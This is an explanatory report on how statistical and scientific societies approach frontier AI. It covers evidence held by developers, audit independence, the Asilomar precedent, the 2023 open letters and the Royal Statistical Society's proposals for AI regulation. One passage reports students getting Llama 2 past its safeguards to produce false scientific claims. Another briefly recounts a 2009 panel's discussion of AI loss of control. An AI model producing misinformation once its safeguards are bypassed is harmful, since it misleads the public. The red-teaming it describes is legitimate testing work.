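# Professional statistical and scientific societies on frontier AI: independent safety research and the case for regulation

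## What scientific societies are, and why frontier AI raises a question for them

Scientific societies are membership organisations of researchers that publish journals, hold meetings, award prizes and sometimes advise governments. Most of their work matters only within their discipline, but in 2026 several of them, or groups of their members, took up the question of what governments should do about artificial intelligence (AI), which affects nearly everyone. Their answers differ a good deal. The Royal Statistical Society in London wants regulators to have more statistical skill and stronger powers to demand evidence, and is mainly concerned with AI in ordinary use. A group of mathematicians in the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wants the society to treat the pace of AI development as an emergency.

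Governments listen to scientific societies because their members can judge the evidence in their field. This is harder with the most advanced AI systems, known in the industry as frontier systems, because the few companies that build them hold most of the evidence about how they work and fail. A society that wants to speak about these systems has to reason from what the companies publish and what outsiders can test, or argue that somebody should have the power to find out more.

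### Learned societies, professional bodies and academies

A learned society is a membership body that promotes a discipline. The American Statistical Association, for example, was founded in Boston in 1839 by people who wanted to support the 1840 census. In *Open Discussion* (2025), a column in the association's magazine, Amstat News, its president gives its mission as promoting the practice and profession of statistics.

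A professional body has members who practise an occupation, and it oversees their "knowledge, skills, conduct and practice" (Science Council, *Our definition of a Professional Body*, 2017). Some professional bodies in Britain hold a royal charter, a grant from the Crown that sets out their purposes and powers. The Royal Statistical Society's charter (2023) lets it keep a register of Chartered Statisticians, a title that is optional for members. The society is also a learned society, and it began certifying statisticians when it merged with the Institute of Statisticians.

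A national academy is a body of elected scientists that honours research and advises government. Congress created the American one, the National Academy of Sciences, through an Act Abraham Lincoln signed on 3 March 1863. The Act named the founders, let them choose their successors, and required the Academy to investigate and report on any subject of science whenever a government department asked. The government covers the expenses of this work but pays no fee. The Royal Society fills this role in Britain.

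Besides advising and certifying, these bodies can publish standards of good practice and bring people together. In a November 2023 blog post, Adrian Smith, then president of the Royal Society, described a meeting of ministers, scientists and technology experts that the society held in the week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He wrote that postgraduate students in health and climate science tried that afternoon to get past the safeguards of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and within a few hours had it producing false scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19. The organisers did not need Meta's consent because the company had released the model openly.

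They would have needed the developer's consent for a closed model. None of these bodies can inspect a company, compel it to hand over evidence or forbid it to release a product. The Royal Statistical Society's charter lists twenty-four powers, including running libraries and borrowing money, but none lets the society give orders to outsiders. The society can strike a Chartered Statistician off its register but has no power over the company that employs her.

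The Royal Statistical Society cannot itself require evidence about high-risk AI systems, so it has asked the British government to ensure that regulators can. Its chief executive, Sarah Cumbers, made the request in *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), a letter of 3 August to the minister for AI. She was concerned with AI in high-impact settings, whoever built it, rather than with frontier models specifically.

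### Frontier systems, evaluations and audits

A frontier system, or frontier model, is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and only a few companies can build one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, as better models appear. The term "general-purpose" excludes the many programs that do a single job, such as scoring loan applications.

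An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how reliably, and with what risks. It may be a fixed set of exam questions, or an exercise like the one with Llama 2, in which people play the attacker. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the public does not have. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. An evaluator could test the model with another 100 requests. An auditor would also check whether the company tested the same version it released, ran other tests with worse results, and then followed its own safety policy.

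People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, so two people who both call for audits may want quite different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts a company's reviews of itself as audits in its survey of risk management practices, whereas Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for reviews by third parties with deep access to non-public information.

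Research on an AI system is independent if the system's developer does not employ or direct the researchers and cannot block their findings. The last condition is the hardest for outside testers to meet. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a developer can also undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility, by having too much say over the evaluator's access, notes or records.

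Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. They ask that evaluators also be free of undue influence from whoever supplies their computing power, and that they be able to repeat their tests and continue them from year to year. Their opening example is a 2025 joint testing exercise among government AI institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and earned co-authorship of the report, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself. A university group that tests a model with free credits from its developer is in a similar position, since the developer can stop the credits.

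### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

A statistician who doubts a published result can normally ask for the data or repeat the experiment, but she can rarely do either with a frontier model.

The model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own machines, so outsiders send in text and read the reply. This shows them how the model behaves only on the inputs they try. Access to the weights would allow a much closer examination, but not a complete one. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody, inside or outside the companies, can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output.

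Developers also disclose little about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security, but secrecy can just as easily hide the use of unlicensed material. It also matters for safety. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning dangerous information about biological threats, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has done this if they can't see the data.

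A company also decides which results to publish from the tests it runs before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that the published versions rarely give the exact test conditions or show whether anyone softened or left out a bad result. Some secrecy is sensible here too, since a detailed account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon could itself help someone make one. Finally, the company's logs record what users asked, what the system did and when it went wrong. Because these logs contain private conversations, a developer has a fair argument against handing them over.

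Outsiders also cannot be sure that they are studying the right system, because leading companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. When OpenAI said on 8 September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, it had used internal models that the public could not try, according to the Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Governments are not in a much better position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators, who may demand information only from companies that the law covers but need that information to establish which companies it covers.

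Courts can compel disclosure but often decline to. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence for criminal trials. Judges refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. TrueAllele is a specialised tool, not a frontier model, but the disputes concern a question familiar to statisticians, whether a developer's own validation studies are good enough. In one New Jersey case the court thought they were not, noting that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also cite a similar program whose code another court had opened to inspection. Outsiders had found that it discarded some of the weaker DNA data, which overstated the likelihood of guilt and could not be detected from the documentation.

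A scientific society cannot afford to build a second model to check the first. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about three and a half times a year since 2020. The Royal Statistical Society's total income in 2024 was £2.3 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Royal Statistical Society* register entry.

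Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but harm may come first if they wait for proof. Scientific societies face the same dilemma, and perhaps feel it more, because their members are trained to wait for the data.

### Policies, open letters and articles

News reports tend not to distinguish between what a society has decided, what some of its members have signed, and what one member has written.

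An adopted policy is a position that a society takes in its own name, under its own rules. The Royal Statistical Society's Council adopts policy by simple majority, with at least ten members present. The American Statistical Association has stricter rules. Its bylaws forbid it to support partisan issues, and a resolution on any other matter needs the support of two-thirds of the voting board members who are not required to recuse themselves. Since May 2025 the board has also used a revised list of seven questions before considering a statement. The association should be particularly well placed to respond, and at least one of six other conditions should hold, such as that the issue affects the integrity of science or that members would expect the association to get involved.

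Officers can also write on a society's behalf without a formal board statement. The American association's executive director did this several times in 2025, in letters and social media posts, to register a position with less risk to the institution. Cumbers's letter to the minister likewise gives the Royal Statistical Society's view, though not necessarily that of each of its more than 7,000 members.

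An open letter commits only the people who sign it, whatever titles they hold. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians, all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They called on the society to tell the government and the media that AI is an emergency, according to the Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. Because the letter asked the society to adopt a policy, it cannot be counted as the society's policy.

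An article in a society's magazine or on its website carries even less of the institution's authority, although a president's article carries more than most. In his 2023 post, for example, Smith warned that "hype" about existential risk could distract from known problems such as privacy and bias. The letter to his successor, less than three years later, said that warnings of human extinction "must not be dismissed as 'hype'". Treating both texts as Royal Society policy would give the false impression that the Society had reversed its position.

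### Should a society speak at all?

The obvious argument for a society to speak about frontier AI is its expertise. How reliable a system is, and how its performance varies from one group of people to another, are statistical questions that statisticians have studied for a century. But a society's expertise doesn't cover every question about AI. The mathematicians' letter begins with a claim that its signatories are well able to judge, that the best models now work at the level of top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. It then says it is "highly likely" that the same systems are comparably strong in cybersecurity and in developing biological and chemical agents. That may be true, but mathematicians have no special standing to judge it. This raises the question of how far a society's competence reaches, and whether its members admit it when they go further.

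Societies can also claim to have no commercial stake in AI. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* includes a declaration that none of its signatories has significant involvement with AI companies. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter and published a guest post about it on his blog (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*), but he could not sign because he has collaborated with the industry. Such a condition may exclude the people who know the systems best, which raises the question of whether the remaining signatories know enough.

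People who own no shares in an AI company can still have an interest in the outcome. After 24 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in a separate letter that AI could damage their subject, the Hindustan Times article asked whether mathematicians were "talking their own book". One could ask the same about the Royal Statistical Society, which recommends that the government build up statistical expertise across its regulators. Its members would be natural candidates for those jobs. The recommendation may still be sound, and a fair test is whether it would be convincing if it came from people with nothing to gain.

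Some societies can point to a duty to the public. Under its charter, the Royal Statistical Society exists "for the benefit of the public" and may advise on all matters relating to statistics and its application. It is less clear whether this remit covers threats to humanity's survival.

But societies also fear taking sides. In the Amstat News column, the president of the American association concedes that silence may look like complicity to some members, while a principled stand may drive others away. The president adds that board members are volunteers whose employers may have their own views. The Royal Society has already faced such division. In 2025 many fellows called for it to expel Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, over his part in cutting American research funding, and the society resisted. The head of a frontier developer is therefore a member of an academy whose fellows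 now urge it to warn about AI. Musk himself has echoed the call for AI development to slow down.

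## Earlier cases: from recombinant DNA in 1975 to the AI statements of 2023

Scientists have occasionally agreed to hold back their own research before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. The best-known example is from 1974, when a committee of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments, and they did. The historian Cobb (2025) remarks in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that people bring the episode up whenever a new technology looks alarming. AI researchers were already doing so in 2009, when a panel from one of their societies met at the conference centre the biologists had used.

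### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, mentioned the plan on a summer course, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. He feared the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene from the laboratory into the population. Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment within months. Mertz also wanted no further part in it. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she thought "it's for society to decide", not scientists, whether a discovery benefits society.

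Others thought the caution was excessive. At a meeting on laboratory hazards that Berg organised in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would slow cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives the research would save. Berg replied in effect that the lives at risk included those of people who had no say. Blood tests then showed that all of Berg's own staff had been exposed to SV40, although none had fallen ill.

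Meanwhile the technique was getting easier. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, to carry genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and attendees asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy's president turned to Berg, who formed a committee.

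The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have, and to stop joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged care with other animal DNA but did not ask for a halt. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research, to set up an advisory committee. They were not asking for an indefinite halt, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

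The committee wrote with the endorsement of a division of the Academy's research council, so this was more than an open letter from individuals, but neither the committee nor the Academy could make anyone comply. Many scientists protested, yet all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

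### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting. Most of the others agreed that the work should resume under rules.

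The main idea behind the rules was that precautions should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment:

| Level | Experiments it covers | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Those whose hazards scientists can assess accurately and expect to be small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
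| Low | Those that create new kinds of organism but, on the available evidence, no appreciable new danger | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Those that could well produce an agent able to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, microbes that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
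| High | Those whose consequences could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested microbes |

The participants put most of their hope in biological barriers, which they thought could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. These barriers were bacteria and plasmids that needed such specific conditions that they would die if they escaped. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments at any level of containment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

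They acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and said the rules should therefore start strict and change as evidence came in. They listed what they needed to find out, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and noted that molecular biologists would need help from specialists because they did not usually study such questions.

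The NIH turned the recommendations into official guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The guidelines worked partly because the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were small, and by late 1978 the NIH had begun to relax the rules.

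### What historians credit and criticise

According to the National Library of Medicine, the guidelines prevented problems, left researchers a good deal of freedom and calmed the public, all without legislation. However, Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes local regulation of recombinant DNA around Boston and argues that it made the area's biotechnology industry possible instead of holding it back. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key part in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, and trace how the episode shaped the organisation's role as a policy adviser.

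Critics mostly object to the guest list and the agenda. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they left him out. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent a document but no representative. One of the organisers said that most participants read the document and threw it away. A member of the group told an interviewer that attending would have been "a set-up", with one left-winger among 150 people.

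When he opened the conference, David Baltimore excluded two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. The second exclusion looks worse in hindsight. One of the conference's own working groups had proposed a treaty banning genetically altered microbes for military use, and the organisers left it out of the final statement. Cobb points out that the Soviet Union had by then begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. A paragraph in the final statement probably would not have stopped that programme, but the participants spent nearly all of their three and a half days on accidents rather than deliberate misuse.

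Yi reports that in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the call for a moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg knew about the application but worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions, and few people at Asilomar were aware of it. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded work, and rivalry weakened compliance even at universities. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues kept working with the results after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech avoided the difficulty by building the insulin gene artificially,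 which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

### A panel of AI researchers in 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. The AAAI asked the panel to separate myth from reality in public anxieties about AI, and to consider whether research guidelines or policies constraining what autonomous systems do would be worthwhile.

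Nineteen panelists met at Asilomar in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explain that they chose the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place" for such a meeting, though they also liked its association with socially responsible science. They warn against taking the parallel with the 1975 meeting any further. The biologists had to deal urgently with a sudden new power, whereas AI had made steady progress that AI researchers called somewhat disappointing.

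One part of the panel discussed fears of losing control, including the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design still more intelligent ones. Its members were sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to nearer problems. But they agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do would be valuable. Some also wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion so that its likelihood could be studied.

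Other members looked at nearer-term problems and recommended work on privacy and on systems that can explain their reasoning. They also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did something unforeseen and costly, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns. They knew of no such malware yet, and wanted defensive research to begin before any appeared.

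The interim report is good evidence of what leading AI researchers believed in 2009, but much weaker evidence that they were right, because Horvitz and Selman report the panel's scepticism without giving the reasoning behind it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress was speeding up, above all in machine perception. A society that asks only its own experts about the future learns what they expect at the time, and they may all be wrong in the same direction.

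### The letters and statements of 2023

By 2023 AI researchers were disagreeing in public. On 22 March the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories asked developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They also asked for new AI regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of existing products.

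More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) also named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The number of signatures later passed 31,000.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a much shorter text, the Statement on AI Risk. In its single sentence, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measures, which probably made the statement easier to sign. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI,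 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

Neither text came from a learned society or professional body. The first such body to organise a reply in Britain's debate was BCS, the UK's Chartered Institute for IT, and it took the opposite view. On 7 June it began collecting signatures for a letter declaring that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,370 people signed, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the entrepreneur Ken Olisa. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* noted that none of them ran a major AI company.

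The BCS letter was more cautious about AI than its headline claim. The signatories expected AI to do good only "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right", and they asked for professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. BCS itself wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. It thought a pause would fail because some countries and organisations would ignore it, and those with bad intentions would gain an advantage. This is a serious objection to a pause, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction, which the letter doesn't argue either way. As a professional body for IT, BCS also stood to gain from licensing, and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI.

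Britain's four national academies tried to cover both concerns after the government's summit at Bletchley Park that November. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Academy of Medical Sciences, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society asked for systems to reduce the immediate effects of AI on people's lives as well as longer-term existential risks. They supported comprehensive safety standards and wanted the public involved from the outset. But they gave more weight to near-term risks, saying these "must be addressed" and calling the longer-term ones "important". They did not ask for a pause, a new regulator or any particular law.

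The joint statement was the most authoritative of the four texts because the academies issued it in their own names. Only the one-sentence statement was less specific about what anyone should do. A text that four institutions can all accept is likely to be cautious, particularly when their members disagree. Smith, whose doubts about "hype" appeared the same month, acknowledged that some of the Royal Society's fellows were among those issuing warnings.

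### Whether the extinction warnings served the companies

Some critics thought that talk of extinction suited the companies. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day the Statement on AI Risk came out, quoted the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who accused the industry of pointing to an imaginary monster to draw attention away from what it was doing, such as taking other people's data, using enormous amounts of energy and spreading bias and misinformation. Goudarzi also asked why the developers kept building if they were so worried.

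In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the usual reply that governments and companies should deal with misinformation and malicious use now and also prepare for more advanced systems. He argued that institutions should be in place before a disaster, and cited COVID-19 as a danger the public had not been thinking about.

Hendrycks is right that a government can work on both problems, but ministers have limited time, and the critics were partly complaining about who got it. The charge also fits the one-sentence statement better than the pause letter. An executive could sign the statement and appear responsible without promising anything, which might have helped his company. The pause would have hurt OpenAI, the leading company, by stopping the work it was best placed to do next. It might have helped OpenAI's rivals, who could have used the six months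 to catch up, and by July Musk had launched an AI business. None of this settles whether the warnings were true, and Hinton and Bengio signed the same statement as Altman.

### How much of the Asilomar analogy survives

Horvitz and Selman declined to press the comparison with 1975 because AI was moving slowly. Hardly anyone would give that reason today. The larger difference from 1975 now is that most of the scientists who call for restraint don't do the work they want to restrain.

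Berg and his colleagues were asking other biologists to give up experiments that they wanted to do themselves, and the biologists had the power to stop those experiments. The professors who signed the pause letter could not stop a training run at OpenAI, and neither can the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society in September 2026. The executives who signed the Statement on AI Risk could have stopped their own companies' work, but that statement, unlike the pause letter, contained no request for them to act.

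The other problem is money. A biologist who broke the rules in 1976 risked losing her NIH grant. Frontier developers pay for their models with their own and their investors' money, so no public funder has comparable power over them. Yi's history suggests that this difference matters, because the voluntary system came under strain as soon as companies and patents entered the field. Frontier AI looks more like the race to clone the insulin gene than like the conference that preceded it. The UCSF case also shows that public funding did not guarantee compliance, so AI would not necessarily be safe if universities built it.

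The 1974 request was also easier to follow, because a biologist could tell from the letter whether her next experiment was on the list. A developer asked not to train anything "more powerful than GPT-4" would have had to predict a model's power before training it, and the 2023 letter did not define "powerful".

The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated, as people who think the same of the fears about AI can fairly point out. Biologists learned this by running experiments under precautions, and the pause itself lasted only about seven months, so overestimating the danger did little harm. It would be harder to argue that the same outcome is likely for AI, since the two technologies have little in common beyond the initial uncertainty about them.

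The approach to uncertainty does carry over. The scientists at Asilomar admitted what they did not know, matched precautions to their best estimate of the risk, ruled out a few experiments and planned to revise everything as they learned more. A regulator could apply the same method to AI companies if it had the power to enforce the resulting rules. The 1974 committee addressed the government as well as its colleagues, asking the director of the NIH to set up an advisory body and write guidelines. A scientific society can make that kind of request today, even if none of its members has an experiment to stop.

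## The Royal Statistical Society's case for statistics in AI regulation

In 2024 the Royal Statistical Society asked the British government to fund better methods for testing AI. By July 2026 it wanted regulators to have the power to make companies test their own systems and hand over the results.

### How the requests changed

After the general election of July 2024, the society wrote a *Post-Election Briefing* on the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. The society asked the institute to fund a unit of statisticians and data scientists to develop new ways of evaluating AI. It praised the institute's testing software but thought current methods had serious gaps. Tests were often narrow and hard to compare with one another, and their text did not resemble the language people really use. Evaluators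 also tended to run them once, before release, although many AI tools change afterwards.

The society's example was a program that reads medical scans. Such a program has to be at least as accurate as a doctor and handle images that vary a great deal. It also has to balance two kinds of error, because a program that misses very few tumours may wrongly flag many healthy patients. The society thought Britain could repeat an earlier success in medicine. In 1993 the National Health Service (NHS) set up a programme to assess the costs and effects of new treatments, when there were many trials but no clear centre of expertise for weighing their results. The society credits the programme with making Britain a world leader in evaluating health care.

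Later in 2024 the society set up an AI Task Force. Its chair, Donna Phillips, was a statistician who had worked for the Department for Education and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to an interview the society published, *Donna Phillips, Chair of the RSS AI Task Force*. The task force's first major paper, *RSS Position Paper* (2025), responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand Britain's AI industry and the use of AI. The society supported the plan but pointed out that most organisations would buy AI tools instead of building frontier systems, and would need to be able to tell which tools worked. In its boldest request so far, it wrote that "general regulation is required" and suggested that AISI become a statutory body responsible for ensuring that all AI in the UK is ethical and open to audit. This would have made AISI close to a single AI regulator.

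The society's best-known paper on the subject, *AI is Statistics* (2026), came out on 2 March with nine recommendations. Some were about education, such as teaching pupils to question AI tools statistically. Others were for regulators to adopt a common statistical framework, and for organisations that use AI in high-stakes decisions to show how it performs on data unlike those it was trained on. Jonathan Everett, the society's head of policy, said afterwards that the paper was meant to make "a provocative case" and start conversations. Everett (2026) wrote in *Quarterly Policy Blog* that the paper became the society's most widely read policy publication for some time.

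The task force followed it on 8 July with *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), which makes five recommendations and focuses on regulators. The society published both papers in its own name, so they represent its positions as well as the task force's. On 3 August its chief executive put three of the five recommendations to Kanishka Narayan, the new Minister for AI. Since then the society has been approaching ministers and regulators, as Everett explains in *A conversation with the RSS Head of Policy*, and has scheduled a Members Week event, "The future of statistics in AI regulation".

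### Why the society thinks AI regulation is a statistical problem

The argument begins with how a language model writes. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one of the more likely words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Testers therefore learn very little from one good answer and need to collect many to find out how often the system is right.

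A high average accuracy can hide poor results for one group. Suppose a chatbot that advises on welfare benefits answers 950 of 1,000 enquiries correctly. If 900 of the enquiries came from native English speakers and 100 from people writing in a second language, the chatbot could have been right 97% of the time for the first group and only 77% for the second. A regulator who saw only the overall figure of 95% would not know that nearly a quarter of the second group got bad advice.

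Performance also changes over time. Many models work well only on inputs similar to their training data and may fail when the population or circumstances change (distribution shift). Developers also update their models frequently, so a system that passed a test in January may behave differently in June. The society therefore calls one-off approval "often a weak form of oversight" and wants regulators to keep monitoring systems after release. Users cannot easily notice these problems, because a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and most AI tools have no natural way to show how uncertain they are.

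The society concludes that regulators need statistical evidence and staff who can judge it. It gives the example of live facial recognition, where people sometimes claim a level of accuracy without saying how they chose the test sample, how large the margin of error is, or how the system performs on different demographic groups. An official without statistical training might not notice these omissions. The government has since announced a legal framework for police use of the technology and an oversight body with powers to enforce standards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). The oversight body could ask for the information missing from such accuracy claims.

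Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but the society's March paper goes too far when it claims that statistical tests can provide "objective thresholds" for qualities such as fairness and security, and that evaluators could combine these qualities into a single score. Statistics can show how much worse the benefits chatbot serves people writing in a second language, but not how large a gap the public should accept or how much accuracy is worth giving up to close it. Ministers or regulators have to decide that, and a single score would make their decision harder to see.

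### The sector-based model

Britain has no AI regulator. Since 2023 the government has asked existing regulators to apply broad principles such as safety, fairness and transparency in their own fields. At least 13 of them have responsibilities related to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Several authorities may therefore regulate the same language model: the medicines regulator if it works as a medical device, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) if a bank uses it to give advice, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) whenever it handles personal data. The FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the competition regulator coordinate through a voluntary forum, which Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026) describes.

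The European Union has a more centralised system. Its AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, and providers of systems for those uses must meet requirements on matters such as documentation, human oversight and performance before the systems go into service.

The main advantage of the British model is that a regulator who knows hospitals or banks is more likely to know which mistakes matter there. Its main disadvantage is that some uses of AI fall between regulators. Responsibility is also hard to assign when one company builds a model, another puts it into a product, and a third organisation relies on that product. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the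 committee called for a single regulator.

In the July paper, the Royal Statistical Society declines to "adjudicate" between the British and European approaches, and says it wants to help make oversight by sector work. A month later, in its letter to the minister, it went slightly further and said its work supports "the broad logic" of the British model. In January 2025 it had wanted AISI to be responsible for all AI in the country, and the July paper does not explain the change. The reason may be tactical, since a government that has decided against a central regulator is more likely to listen to advice on improving the regulators it has.

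### The five recommendations

The society divided the July paper's recommendations between government and regulators in *RSS launches report on role of statistics in AI regulation*. The table follows that division.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Make somebody responsible for gaps in AI regulation | Government | An office finds uses of AI that no regulator covers, decides who should cover them, and checks regularly that the chosen regulator has the statistical skill |
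| Evaluate AI as people actually use it | Regulators | Tests show how performance varies between groups and over time; government pays for research into better methods |
| Let regulators require new evidence on high-risk systems | Government | Firms have to run tests and report the results, as well as hand over existing records |
| Build statistical capability | Regulators | Regulators set up their own statistical teams or share a pool of experts |
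| Give statistical guidance to organisations that use AI | Regulators | Buyers learn to check that tests match their own use of a system, and that an updated model is as good as the old one before it goes live |

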